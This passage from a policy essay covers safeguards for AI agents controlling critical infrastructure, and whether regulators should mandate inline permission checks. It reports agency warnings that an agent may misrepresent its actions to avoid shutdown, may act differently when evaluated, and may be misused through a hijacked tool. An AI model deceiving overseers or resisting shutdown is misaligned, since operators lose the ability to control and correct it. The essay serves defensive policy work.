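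The six agencies recommend that organizations never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and that they use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Using an agent to adjust a large generator would be hard to reconcile with that advice. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts. If the operator later withdraws a permission, or an intruder takes over one of the agent's tools, commands may still go through under the old approval.

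One of their scenarios shows how this can mislead an auditor. A company gives a purchasing agent wide access to payments, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. An intruder then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's identity.

In another scenario, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete the logs, but the employee does not. A check at the tool call could stop the deletion if it compared the request with both the agent's and the employee's permissions.

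CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. Recommendations from an advisory system can go through the operator's existing process for approving changes. Where AI updates control logic itself, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to determine when a person steps in. The sensor readings would also help against the false telemetry in Xia's tests, if they reach the operator through a separate channel.

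The agencies advise operators to plan for AI systems to fail safely. The operator should set the level of performance below which control returns to conventional automation or to staff, and write down how to bypass or replace the AI system. Staff need to keep practising manual control, since heavy use of AI can erode the skills they need to take over. The agencies also recommend contracts that let the operator switch off AI features in the equipment it buys, and they want vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

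ASD's ACSC and its partners add that an agent may misrepresent what it is doing to avoid being shut down. The stop control should therefore cut off the agent's credentials or network access rather than rely on the agent to obey an instruction.

| Subject | Binding from December 2027, for high-risk systems | Advice that operators can follow now |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges | Protection against unauthorized interference | The narrowest access that works, with permission checked at each call |
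| Human approval | Competent staff who can overrule the system | A person in the loop for active control |
| Safe failure | Resilience to faults, with fail-safe plans as one option | Preset thresholds for returning to conventional or manual control |
| Shutdown | A way to halt the system in a safe state | Written bypass procedures and the right to disable AI features |

### Should regulators require inline checks?

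The SEC's market access rule is a precedent for going further than the AI Act or the agencies' advice. The main argument for a similar rule on agents is that it could prevent blackouts, while reporting one within two days doesn't help the people who lost power. An operator also doesn't bear the full cost of a blackout, so it may spend less on prevention than its customers would want. Testing before deployment can't fully replace such a rule because, as ASD's ACSC and its partners point out, agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated.

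A mandate could also give auditors better evidence, because every operator it covered could log refused requests as well as completed actions. Without one, the operators with the weakest controls would probably also have the poorest records.

Opponents can reasonably object that rules written into law go out of date. NERC's standards are slow to revise, and the EU had to postpone its own requirements by 16 months because the supporting standards were late. If a law prescribed a particular kind of filter in 2026, operators could still be maintaining it long after better ones were available. The SEC largely avoided this problem by requiring brokers to run the check but letting each broker set its own limits. But brokers could then choose poor limits or, as at Knight Capital, fail to connect a limit to the system it was meant to control.

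Cost is a stronger objection for small operators. As a rough illustration, suppose maintaining a check costs $47,300 a year, the SEC's estimate for a broker. A utility with 5 million customers would pay about one cent per customer, and one with 5,000 would pay $9.46. Exempting small operators would leave the same gap that CIP-010 leaves for groups of small battery sites. Small operators could share a service instead, but one bad update might then stop all their agents at once, much as a CrowdStrike update crashed its customers' computers.

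The most serious objection is that a mandatory check can create false confidence. Knight had inline checks and a certificate signed by its chief executive. In Xia's tests, the ordinary check failed badly when the data were false, but its log would have shown that it ran every time. Koch distinguishes proof that a check ran from proof that the system is safe. If inspectors only confirm that a check exists, operators have little reason to find out what it misses.

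These objections count against a broad mandate more than a narrow one. A regulator could limit the requirement to actions that pass the four-part test and could kill someone or cut off supply to many people. It could require a check that the agent cannot bypass, regular tests with unsafe requests and false data, and a record of refusals. The operator would choose the limits and the technology. The evidence for even this narrow rule comes mostly from stock markets and simulations, so a regulator should first try it with a few operators and measure how often the check wrongly rejects an action.

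The EU could go partway toward this without a new law. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, and could use them to describe which infrastructure actions call for an inline check. Guidelines don't bind providers as the Act does, but a provider that ignored them would probably have to explain to its national authority how else it had controlled the risk.
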